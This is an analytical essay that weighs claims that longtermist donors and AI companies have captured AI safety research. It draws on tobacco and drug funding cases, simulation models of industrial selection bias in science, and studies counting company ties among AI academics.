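# Longtermism, AI companies and academic capture: the criticism and the evidence

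## What the critics claim, and what capture would mean

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, should weigh heavily or most in what we do now. In the early 2020s, a number of philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners began to argue that this view shapes research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and therefore what the public hears about the technology. They blame the donors who hold the view and the companies that profit from it, chiefly those that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They often call the result capture, a term from the study of regulation, where it describes an agency that serves the industry it oversees. Defenders of these donors and companies reply that people can fear advanced AI without any theory about the far future, and that a researcher's source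 of funding does not show that the research is wrong.

### Longtermism and the movement it came from

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded EA, as Alice Crary recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Radical Philosophy, 2023). Its members at first concentrated on global poverty and factory-farmed animals, but many later turned to existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The risks longtermists usually rank highest are engineered pathogens and AI whose aims conflict with ours.

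"Longtermism" can refer to a mild doctrine or a severe one. In a 2019 post on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, MacAskill considered defining it either as particular concern that long-run outcomes go well or as the view that we should be *most* concerned about long-run outcomes. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who belonged to the movement before turning against it, reports in Salon's *Selling "longtermism"* that MacAskill thought the severe version was probably right but preferred the mild one because the wider public found it "intuitively attractive". MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defend the severe version in an academic paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Crary criticizes both versions, but much of the critics' argument that longtermism makes present suffering negligible applies only to the severe one.

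According to Crary, that version rests on a factual claim and a moral one. The factual claim is that this is an unusually dangerous and promising time for humanity. The moral claim is that each additional person who lives a good enough life makes the world better, so the loss from extinction includes everyone who might have lived as well as everyone who dies. The size of that loss depends on how many people could live. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the Milky Way could hold some 10⁴⁵ digital people, conscious beings who live in simulated worlds. If one grants that figure, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in a billion billion is worth 10²⁷ lives, far more than any programme against poverty could save.

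### The risk to people now alive

People can worry about extinction without that arithmetic. If advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths is 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million, without counting anyone unborn. "Expected" means that 80 million is the average over a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does.

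Spread over a century, the 1% risk comes to 800,000 expected deaths a year, somewhat more than the 600,000 or so from malaria. Spread over a decade, it comes to 8 million a year. Someone who gives no weight to future generations would count either figure as a serious problem, though one among several. Under longtermism, extinction outranks every other problem, even when its probability is minute. Torres cites the futurist Bruce Tonn, who puts the chance of human extinction between one in tens of millions and one in tens of billions. At one in ten million, the expected deaths among the living number 800, and at one in ten billion, less than one. Someone who counts only the living can safely ignore such odds, but a strong longtermist who believes in 10⁴⁵ future people cannot.

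The dispute is therefore about the probability. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, press this point hardest in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They argue that expected-value reasoning works best with frequencies from repeated trials, whereas the odds of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements that researchers collect by polling experts about something that has never happened. They direct this objection at longtermists, but it applies equally to the 80 million figure. It seems the best objection in this literature, but someone who holds that no number is justified has no better grounds for a number close to zero.

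The critics also object that calculations of this kind leave no room for rights, which a large enough benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh. A reader could accept both that objection and the 80 million figure. It would follow that the risk of extinction deserves work, but doesn't excuse anyone from dealing with discrimination or surveillance today.

### The companies' stated reasons

If longtermism influenced the companies, we would expect to see it in how they explain themselves, but there is little trace of it there. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity, and it states that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which annotates AI policy documents, summarizes the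 passage on benefits as two commitments: that AGI benefits everyone, and that it does no harm and does not unduly concentrate power. Despite its longtermist-sounding heading, the "Long-term safety" section commits OpenAI to doing research that would make AGI safe and to getting others in the field to adopt that research widely. "All of humanity" could include people not yet born, but OpenAI does not base its case on how many of them there might be.

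The company's later statements are even further from philosophy. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists democratization, empowerment, prosperity and resilience as its principles. Fortune (2026) reviewed nine years of OpenAI's tax filings and found that the company had changed its mission statement six times and had removed every reference to safety in the 2025 form. But OpenAI still writes elsewhere that powerful systems must remain safe and under human control.

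Anthropic's founders give a fuller argument, based on the near future. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they write that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, that this could begin "perhaps in the coming decade", and that they are not confident it will go well. They admit that almost everyone who has claimed such importance for their own work has been wrong. A reader who cared only about people now living could accept every step, because the argument's urgency comes from the early date, not from the trillions of descendants a longtermist would cite.

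A critic can fairly answer that public documents are poor evidence of private motives. MacAskill chose a definition with its reception in mind, and company founders may do the same. Mission statements also wouldn't reveal connections such as the one Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and former co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team, described in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres. She said that most of Anthropic's money had come from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor whose exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in 2022. (According to TIME, Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a critical paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.) Funding ties like that bear on motive and need separate examination. The documents do show that the companies'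 public case doesn't depend on longtermism, so refuting longtermism would not refute that case.

### Three accusations

The critics make three different accusations, often in the same paragraph. They say that company money distorts academic research, that longtermist donors decided what the field of AI safety studies, and that warnings of catastrophe sell products or shape regulation.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now heads the Signal Foundation, makes the case about company money in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argues that the celebrated AI advances of the preceding decade came mainly from data and computing power held by a few large companies, and hardly at all from new science. Academics who want to study modern AI therefore need what those companies own, which gives the companies a say in what anyone knows about their business. She compares this with the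 US military's hold over science in the Cold War, when those who dissented suffered for it. In a passage reproduced on a mailing list at The Mail Archive, she adds that the companies also fund and promote "their weakest critics". In her account, dependence is enough to give companies this influence without bribery, and longtermism plays no part. The sociologist Jenna Burrell and the researcher Jacob Metcalf come close to linking company money with longtermism. Hendrix (2024) quotes them as writing that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. The best-known attempt to count company ties among AI academics is the Grey Hoodie study, whose title alludes to the tobacco industry.

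The accusation against donors comes mainly from Gebru and Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres calls transhumanism, the project of using technology to enhance or surpass the human species, the backbone of the bundle, and longtermism combines the bundle's themes into one view of the future. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal 2025) summarises their paper, which draws on the leading figures' writings, investigative reporting on who finances whom, and histories of eugenics. They conclude that the movements share ancestors, members, a belief in coming utopia or doom, and discriminatory attitudes, and that a handful of current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars behind them. Gebru's institute, DAIR, concludes in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that people who build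 AGI use the language of safety "to evade accountability". This kind of evidence can show where the movements came from, who is friends with whom, and who pays whom. It does not compare research that these donors funded with research that they did not, so it cannot show how much of the field would look different without them.

Crary focuses less on where longtermism came from than on why rich people like it. She argues that it appeals to them because longtermists don't challenge the economic system. In her account, they tell a donor who made a fortune in that system that he is well placed to save the world, and say nothing about how he made the money. She adds that large private foundations of every kind, now including longtermist ones, shape public life with little public control.

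Some of what these critics describe also appears in work that blames nobody for it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that most researchers would agree, if asked, that AI safety covers any effort to reduce harm from AI. In practice, the field often treats work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal and reserves the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The definition matters because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding, whom policymakers consult and which researchers count as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini document the pattern and argue against it, but they do not trace it to donors.

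The third accusation concerns warnings of catastrophe, and it fits an economic theory of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler's version, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and designed and operated mainly for its benefit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the process need not be corrupt. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it and hurt start-ups. Müller and Spielkamp make a different charge. They argue that catastrophe is a convenient subject for a company because it threatens no current product and makes the company look responsible. In their account, profits continue if AI stays controllable and cease to matter if it does not. Victor Zhenyi Wang, who studies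 the rival meanings of "safety" in US policy, argues similarly in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) that phrases such as "catastrophic risk" support ideas of safety that serve particular commercial and political interests. All of this shows that companies could benefit from alarm, but not whether they raise it for that reason.

### Where the critics contradict one another

These critics are not allies, and some of their claims conflict. Sacks complains that frightened legislators will regulate AI too much. Gebru, Müller and Spielkamp complain that talk of extinction helps companies escape rules on labour, discrimination and data. The same warnings could have these two effects on different laws, but both cannot be the main effect on the same law.

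The political alignments are just as confused. Müller and Spielkamp write that longtermism and effective altruism fit well with the political activity of "the current US administration". Yet Sacks, speaking for that administration, attacked the AI company most closely associated with effective altruism. Gebru and Torres list Peter Thiel, who ran PayPal with Sacks, among the billionaires of the bundle. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses Sacks's term "regulatory capture" to mean nearly the opposite of what he means, interference by the whole industry in which governments are accomplices.

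The critics also disagree about what drives events. Whittaker thinks it is the ownership of data and computers, while Gebru and Torres think it is ideology, which they say drives the race to AGI even though many who work on AGI do not share it. If Gebru and Torres are right, the leaders of AI companies mean what they say about doom, and the case that doom is a sales technique is much weaker. Crary grants that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, but does not accept this as a defence. Gebru tries to combine sincere belief with corporate interest when she calls the movement a secular religion that "aligns very well with large corporations". That is coherent if wealthy people pick the sincere beliefs that suit them, but this is a claim about selection and would have to be tested as one.

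The breadth of the TESCREAL label makes the theory harder to test. Torres places in the bundle both accelerationists, who think AGI unlikely to kill everybody, and "doomers" such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think it likely to. If the same ideology explains both the call to build faster and the call to stop, it can explain almost any behaviour. The theory also doesn't easily explain why people outside the bundle share the fear of extinction. Gebru says that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, did not belong to the bundle and took up this fear after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. She treats this as a conversion, but Bengio might equally be a well-informed scientist who changed his mind.

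The critics also disagree about how much of longtermism to reject. Müller and Spielkamp accept its moral claim that future people matter, which they call valid, but object to the mathematics that usually accompanies it. Torres identifies as a passionate advocate of long-term thinking but not as a longtermist. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, would drop the preoccupation with extinction and return to poverty and education. Crary thinks even that remedy is hopeless, because she believes effective altruists cannot see structural injustice at all.

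### Ties, conflicts of interest and capture

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for ties, conflicts of interest and capture. A tie is any link that could give a researcher a stake in a funder's interests: a grant, a salary, equity, a past job, or access to computing power, data or models. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, could bias a professional judgement, whether or not it does. OpenAI uses the phrase in roughly this sense in its Charter, promising to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders "that could compromise broad benefit". Capture is stronger than either, and occurs when a funder's ties shift a field's questions or conclusions in a way that serves the funder's interest.

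A critic who alleges capture therefore has to show that some researchers have a tie to a funder, that their work favours the funder more than the work of researchers without the tie does, and that the tie caused the difference. Research on tobacco and drugs provides an example of each.

In 2006 Claudia Henschke of Weill Cornell Medical College and her colleagues reported that CT scans could catch lung cancer early enough to cure most patients. Two years later the New York Times revealed that a foundation helping to fund the study had received nearly all its money, $3.6 million, from the parent company of the cigarette maker Liggett. Readers deserved to know about this tie, but it did not show that the scans failed. A large trial funded by the US government later found that such scans cut lung cancer deaths among heavy smokers by about a fifth.

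The standard example of a difference in the work is a 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, who collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with tobacco-industry affiliations, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. Barnes and Bero checked whether the articles' quality, topic or peer review could account for the gap, and only the affiliation did. Even a gap this large doesn't establish whether the money changed what these authors thought or the companies sought out authors who already thought passive smoking was not harmful.

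Showing that funding changed a study's conclusions usually requires internal evidence. In 2001 academic psychiatrists published Study 329, a trial paid for by SmithKline Beecham, and reported that the antidepressant paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated in adolescents. Court cases later brought out an internal document from 1998 in which the company acknowledged that the trial had not shown the drug to work, and called it commercially unacceptable to say so. In 2015 independent researchers reanalysed the same patients' data and found the drug neither effective nor safe. Because both analyses used the same data and the company had recorded its commercial motive, there is little room for an innocent explanation.

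Allegations about AI are harder to bring to that standard, and the last condition, that the shift favours the funder, is harder to apply. A cigarette company wants sales. A donor who funds research on extinction because he fears extinction gets more of the research he wanted, and it would be odd to call every successful grant capture. The word fits better if the donor also gains in some other way, such as through shares in an AI company, or if researchers reach conclusions he likes that their evidence does not support. A captured field can still be right, so while the history of a belief may be a reason to check it again, as with the lung scans, only the checking can show whether it is false.

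## How funding can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a funder can mislead a whole field without changing any researcher's mind. In what they call industrial selection, the funder supports researchers whose honest methods already favour it, and those researchers become more numerous. Similarly, the tobacco companies may have found authors who already believed passive smoking was harmless, rather than changing their minds. Rules on conflicts of interest mostly guard against funders changing researchers' minds.

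### The heart drugs

Their historical case comes from cardiology. Arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats, precede most heart attacks, so many doctors in the 1970s and 1980s expected drugs that suppressed arrhythmias to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make some arrhythmias worse and that most patients with arrhythmias needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted arrhythmias instead, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

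Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who stayed enthusiastic about the drugs kept their funding, published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Counting heartbeats became the normal method, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

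Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with industry, so he could truthfully say that the money had not changed his views. Besides funding research, the companies organised the conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs, arranged for Morganroth to chair it, and left researchers with other views off the programme. But many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, so the field could still correct itself.

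### Scientists whom money cannot sway

The money might still have influenced the cardiologists unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner simulated scientists whose beliefs funding cannot affect. They started from a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which a group of scientists repeatedly choose between two actions, such as giving a drug or withholding it. Each action succeeds with a fixed probability that the scientists do not know. In every round, each scientist runs trials of the action she thinks is better, then learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

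The scientists learn by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In Zollman's version, a scientist's opinion of an action consists of two numbers, h and m, which work like counts of past hits and misses. If she sees x successes in n new trials, she adds x to h and n − x to m, and her estimate of the action's success rate becomes

(h + x) / (h + m + n).

A scientist who starts with h = m = 1 estimates a 50% chance of success. If she then sees 60 successes in 100 trials, her estimate rises to 61/102, or about 60%. She gives her colleagues' trials the same weight as her own, and the formula does not include money.

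Holman and Bruner made three changes. The first is that scientists differ in output, each running between 50 and 100 trials a round. The second is that they differ in method, so the same drug can have a different success rate for two scientists because one counts regular heartbeats as success and the other counts survivors. The model draws each scientist's rates from a normal distribution centred on the true rate, and the variance of that distribution, σ², measures how diverse the methods are.

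The last change is turnover. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist, picked at random, leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs and random output but copies the methods of someone already there. The chance of copying scientist k is

Eₖ / ΣEₙ,

which is k's output divided by the total output of everyone the newcomer could copy. This is the model's merit system: productive scientists train more successors.

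Holman and Bruner then added a company that wants to sell the drug. It funds scientist i whenever

pᵢ > p + T,

where p is the drug's true success rate, pᵢ is its success rate by that scientist's methods, and T is a threshold. Funding adds F trials a round to the scientist's output. That gives her more influence on her colleagues now and makes newcomers more likely to copy her methods later.

The main simulations had 20 scientists. Giving the drug succeeded 45% of the time, and withholding it succeeded 50% of the time. T was 0.03, and F was 0, 20 or 100. The company therefore funded anyone whose methods put the drug's success rate above 48%. This is a modest demand, because 48% is still below the true success rate without treatment. If σ were also 0.03, about one scientist in six would qualify at the start.

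### When independent money makes things worse

Even without the company, diverse methods led every scientist to give the inferior drug in many runs with moderate σ². Company funding made this more likely even when F and T were small, and the more the company spent, the less often the scientists agreed on the truth. The results were similar whether the scientists were closely or loosely connected. If all the scientists used the same methods, the company had nobody to select and its money did no harm. Its influence therefore depended on the diversity of methods that philosophers of science often recommend as a protection against bias.

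Holman and Bruner tested public money as a remedy by adding an agency to their model. The agency, based on the US National Science Foundation, funds every scientist who runs more than 75 trials a round. It made the community considerably more accurate when it ignored company-funded trials, but less accurate when it counted them towards the 75. Before any funding, scientists' output is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so half of those without company money qualify. If company-funded trials count, a company grant worth 20 trials lifts anyone who started above 55 over the threshold, so 90% of company-funded scientists qualify. The agency then favours the scientists the company chose, even though it has no view about the drug.

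Something similar may happen in real universities. Many of the industry-funded arrhythmia researchers also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health. *What, Me Worry?* (2021), a review of research on partnerships between universities and industry, cites a finding that academics who work moderately with companies gain in reputation and win more public grants, though heavy involvement harms their reputation. They also tend to publish more, until company work exceeds 30–40% of their projects. But companies are drawn to researchers who are already prolific, so these figures do not show how much of the output the money produced. Morganroth did well by the measures such studies use, which are paper counts and journal rankings, but as the review points out, those measures cannot show whether the papers are right.

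### The arithmetic of a merit system

A simplified example, which is an illustration and not a result from the paper, shows how quickly selection can compound. Half the labs in a field use method A and half use method B. A funder who likes method A triples the output of the labs that use it. When the current generation retires, new posts go to people trained in each method in proportion to its output. If A's share of labs is s, its share of output is 3s out of a total of 3s + (1 − s), so its share in the next generation is

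3s / (1 + 2s).

The table shows the results for two cases. In the first, all new posts go to methods according to their output. In the second, only half are allocated this way, and the rest go to methods in proportion to the number of labs each already has.

| Share of labs using method A | Start | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new posts follow output | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
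| Half of new posts follow output | 50% | 63% | 73% | 81% |
| No new posts follow output | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Nobody in any row has changed their mind. In the bottom row, the funding still gives method A 75% of the papers, but this advantage never grows. If the funder withdrew after the third generation, A's share in the top row would stay at 96%, because the two methods would again be equally productive per lab.

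Tripling is a generous assumption. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a grant of 20 trials raised an average scientist's output by only 27%. At that rate, method A would take nine or ten generations to reach 90%, rather than two.

### A funder that has to learn

Holman and Bruner's company knows in advance how favourable each scientist's methods are, which no real company could. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that this knowledge was driving the result. They built a funder that learns by trial and error, using a reinforcement learning technique called Q-learning. The funder keeps a table of the reward it expects from funding, or not funding, each of 100 scientists. After each decision it revises the entry by the rule

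Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the scientist, a is the decision, and r is the reward, which is higher when the study favours the industry. The term with γ adds the best reward expected from the next decision, and α determines how far the funder moves towards the new evidence. Half the time the funder decides at random, so it does not commit too early to a scientist who merely looked promising. The simulations ran for 400 cycles.

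The two authors expected this ignorance to weaken the effect, but the funder soon learned whom to back. When it was the only source of money, it pulled the scientists away from the truth, and in many runs they never agreed on it. If their methods were diverse enough, most came to believe the opposite. Scientists were much better at reaching the truth when the funder chose at random. When both kinds of funder were present, methods had to be more diverse before the industry could mislead most scientists.

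The scientists in this version never change their methods, leave or train successors. Selection can therefore mislead a field within a single generation, just by determining which studies exist. But the model also makes the funder's task easier, because its scientists learn only from funded studies, whereas a real company's critics can often publish without its help. The model sets α at 1.05, so every revision slightly overshoots the evidence. The paper reports that this value seems to affect only how long the model takes to settle, and leaves a fuller check to later work.

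They did not test an agency that rewards merit, so Holman and Bruner's warning about public money still depends on the original model. They do argue that the remedy of ignoring company-funded work would be hard to apply, because an agency would have to identify that work and researchers' disclosures are often unreliable. They think lotteries for research grants, which usually draw only from proposals that have passed a quality check, are worth exploring.

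Neither model can show how much bias in real science arises this way. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point to reviews of clinical trials which found that industry-sponsored studies favour their sponsors more often than independent studies do, although the sponsored studies' methods are at least as good by the usual checks. Selection could explain that pattern, but so could companies testing a drug against a weak competitor or leaving bad results unpublished. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a study of related models, describes such work as providing "how-possibly" information, meaning that it shows a process could happen, and historians have to find out whether it did.

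### Industrial distraction

A funder can select topics as well as methods. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper, who studied asbestos at the US National Cancer Institute with support from the Tobacco Industry Research Council. His research was sound and showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies valued it because evidence of other causes made it easier to obscure the role of cigarettes. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science*, the industry also funded research into hormones and nutrition as causes of cancer.

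In industrial distraction, a company funds sound research on other causes of a harm to draw attention away from its own product. The philosopher David Freeborn, interviewed by Northeastern University (2025), acknowledged that tobacco industry money had improved knowledge of asbestos. He still called it "a genuine case of outright deceit", because the companies knew that tobacco was dangerous and that the research would distract people.

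True findings can mislead even a perfectly rational audience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 1950 thinks there is a 50% chance that smoking causes lung cancer and, independently, a 20% chance that asbestos does, and that lung cancer rates will rise if and only if at least one of them does. The chance of a rise is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%. When she learns that rates have risen, her confidence that smoking causes lung cancer goes up to 0.5/0.6, or 83%. Then she reads Hueper and becomes certain that asbestos causes it. Asbestos alone now accounts for the rise, so the rise is no longer evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and her confidence in that drops back to 50%, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

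The trick works only on people who suspect smoking because of the rise itself. Someone who had compared smokers with non-smokers, none of whom had worked with asbestos, would have no reason to change her mind. This suggests keeping the direct evidence in view as a remedy. Freeborn's paper proposes a similar one, which would require companies that publicise research they have funded to declare the harms of their own products too.

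### Donors and AI safety

Selective funding can shift a field whatever the funder's motive. A donor who pays for research on human extinction because he fears extinction increases the number of researchers of the kind he chooses, just as a drug company does. AI safety researchers who say they held their views before anyone funded them may well be right, as Morganroth could have been if he had said the same, but that would show only that money didn't change their minds. Selection could even meet the causal condition for capture, since the field would contain a different mix of people without the money.

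Funding can shift a field without making it wrong. Holman and Bruner assume that the company backs the inferior treatment, which is why the scientific community in their model goes wrong. If a funder backed the better treatment, the same process would help the community reach the right conclusion. Evidence that donors expanded one school of thought would therefore show their influence, but not that the school is mistaken.

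It is even harder to say what would count as a mistake in the choice of topics. Research on extinction and research on discrimination address different questions, and a field can need both. Suppose a donor triples the output of a topic that occupies 10% of labs. By the formula above, its share grows to 25% in one generation. If the topic deserved 30%, the donor has helped correct its neglect, but if it deserved 5%, the donor has made an imbalance much worse. The model does not include how much attention a topic deserves, which is what the donors and their critics disagree about.

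The models also assume a fixed number of scientists, so one school can grow only if another shrinks. But donors can create new posts. Suppose a field has 50 labs working on each of two topics, and a donor pays for 100 more on the first. The second topic's share drops from 50% to 25%, but it still has its 50 labs. To show that the donor harmed the second topic, critics would need evidence that it lost people, money or attention it would otherwise have had.

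Holman and Bruner also assume that newcomers can copy anyone in the field, whereas research on AI's harms is partly split into two camps, safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 on safety or ethics, about 6%. Using keywords, they classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as about both. They calculated that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. If students also stay in the camp that trained them, a donor to safety research will mainly change which kinds of safety research thrive, and will convert few ethics researchers.

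The two camps may be less separate than that figure suggests, because 51% of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. The near-equal number of papers also does not show that donors have had little effect, because the sample includes conferences devoted to ethics and leaves out unreviewed preprints, and Roytburg and Miller did not record funding.

Much safety research bypasses the academic merit system. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field has its own ways for young researchers to train, find funding and publish. A donor who pays for both training and research does not have to wait for universities to reward output, so selection could work faster than in the model. But work that university hiring committees never read will do less to change who gets university posts.

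Growth in extinction research would not by itself show selection by funders. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) models how a field's habits can shift without a donor, as labs spread according to the scientific credit they earn. More capable AI systems could also have drawn people to the subject. A better test would take researchers who held similar views before any of them had a grant, and compare those who later received donor funding with those who did not. If funders are having a selective effect, the funded researchers should publish more, train more students and place more of them in permanent posts.

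## How much academic AI research has company ties

A charge of capture first requires evidence of company ties. Several teams have counted these ties in AI research, and their figures range from about 10% to 97%, mainly because the teams counted different things. Depending on the study, a tie can be an internship fifteen years ago, a co-author employed by a company or a grant that paid for one paper.

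### The Grey Hoodie study

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They used each professor's website and CV to check whether any of 14 technology companies had ever given the professor a grant or award, paid for part of their doctoral or postdoctoral training, or employed them, even as an intern or consultant. The companies included Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Uber and OpenAI. If a professor had published too little information online to tell, Abdalla and Abdalla recorded the answer as unknown.

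Forty-nine of the professors counted as AI ethics researchers because each had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Company ties were unknown for 16 of them. Of the other 33, 58% had received a company grant or award, and 97% had a tie of some kind.

| Professors | Number | Grant or award, where known | Grant or award, share of all | Any tie, where known | Any tie, share of all |
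|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

(The 88% is less certain than the rest, because the university-by-university figures behind it contain what looks like a copying error.)

The percentages are probably too high because they leave out professors whose ties are unknown. One award listed on a website is enough to show a tie, but ruling out ties requires a full CV. The share of ethics professors who had ever had a tie to a large technology company would fall from 97% to 65% if none of the 16 left out had one, and rise to 98% if all of them did. The same calculation puts the share with a company grant or award between 39% and 71%.

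The share of researchers with company grants was 58% both among ethics researchers and among AI researchers in general. One ethics paper in five years was enough to count as an ethics researcher, so the group probably includes many machine learning professors who wrote about fairness once. Abdalla and Abdalla themselves warn that the companies' growing interest in all kinds of AI could confound the comparison. Based on these figures, the companies seem to have funded AI researchers, some of whom also wrote about ethics, and there is little sign that they singled out ethicists.

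Abdalla and Abdalla also found that all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 2015 to 2019 had at least one organiser with a current or recent affiliation to a large technology company. The exception, a workshop on AI in financial services, instead had four heads of AI from big banks.

They do not claim that the companies set out to influence anyone, and they say they cannot prove intent without internal documents like those that lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to hand over. Nobody has obtained a comparable archive from the technology companies. They chose the tobacco comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because well-meaning academics who read early versions could not see how the money might sway research. They also acknowledge that four elite universities cannot represent academics everywhere.

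### Counting authors and grants

Authors' affiliations are easier to check than their careers because papers list them. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) sorted the affiliations on 58,687 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, by searching for company names and words such as "GmbH" and "Corporation". At least one author had a company affiliation on 27.65% of the papers. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, and 18% at workshops.

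Bosten and Kleinberg call each of these a conflict of interest, because they define any academic who also has a company affiliation as having one. That is reasonable for a professor with a second job at Google, but less so for the 1,574 papers whose authors all had company affiliations, since readers would expect a company's employees to write for their employer. Excluding those papers leaves 14,652, or 25% of the total. Bosten and Kleinberg also did not count grants, shares or past jobs, so their method misses many of the ties in the Grey Hoodie study.

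Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson counted the same kind of tie across AI as a whole. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, they found that 38% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 had an industry co-author, up from 22% in 2000. This figure, too, includes papers that companies produced by themselves, so it is a better measure of industry's share of the field than of academics' ties to companies.

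In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) counted only funding, using the funders that authors thanked in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% and public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, while about 39% of papers named no funder.

In 2020, a paper was more than three times as likely to have a company author as to acknowledge company funding, though the two sets of ten conferences behind these figures were not identical. Salaries probably explain much of the gap, since a Google employee has no grant from Google to acknowledge. Gnewuch and Ruas's "non-funded" group may therefore contain many papers that a company paid for in full. They call their count a lower bound because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and because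 companies also give researchers data, computing power and access to models.

Citations can also make a small sample sound larger than it was. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 10 of 17 commentaries on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, or 59%, had an author with a company tie. Gnewuch and Ruas cite this as 59% of papers on the subject in "top AI journals", although the sample was 17 opinion pieces in two general science journals.

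### What the ties mean

The Grey Hoodie study counts a professor who spent one summer at IBM as a student the same as one whose laboratory would close without Google's money. Of the 32 ethics researchers with a tie, 13 had no known company grant or award, only a past job at a company or company-funded training. Abdalla and Abdalla do not think an old fellowship would consciously bias a professor ten years later, but they think repeated friendly contact makes a company's view of ethics seem natural. They did not test this. They also overstate their data when they write that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". The data show that these professors had received money at some point, not that they still needed it.

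Co-authorship can arise without any payment. Companies hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, so a professor who keeps publishing with former students will soon have company co-authors. Academic and company researchers may also work together just because they are interested in the same problem.

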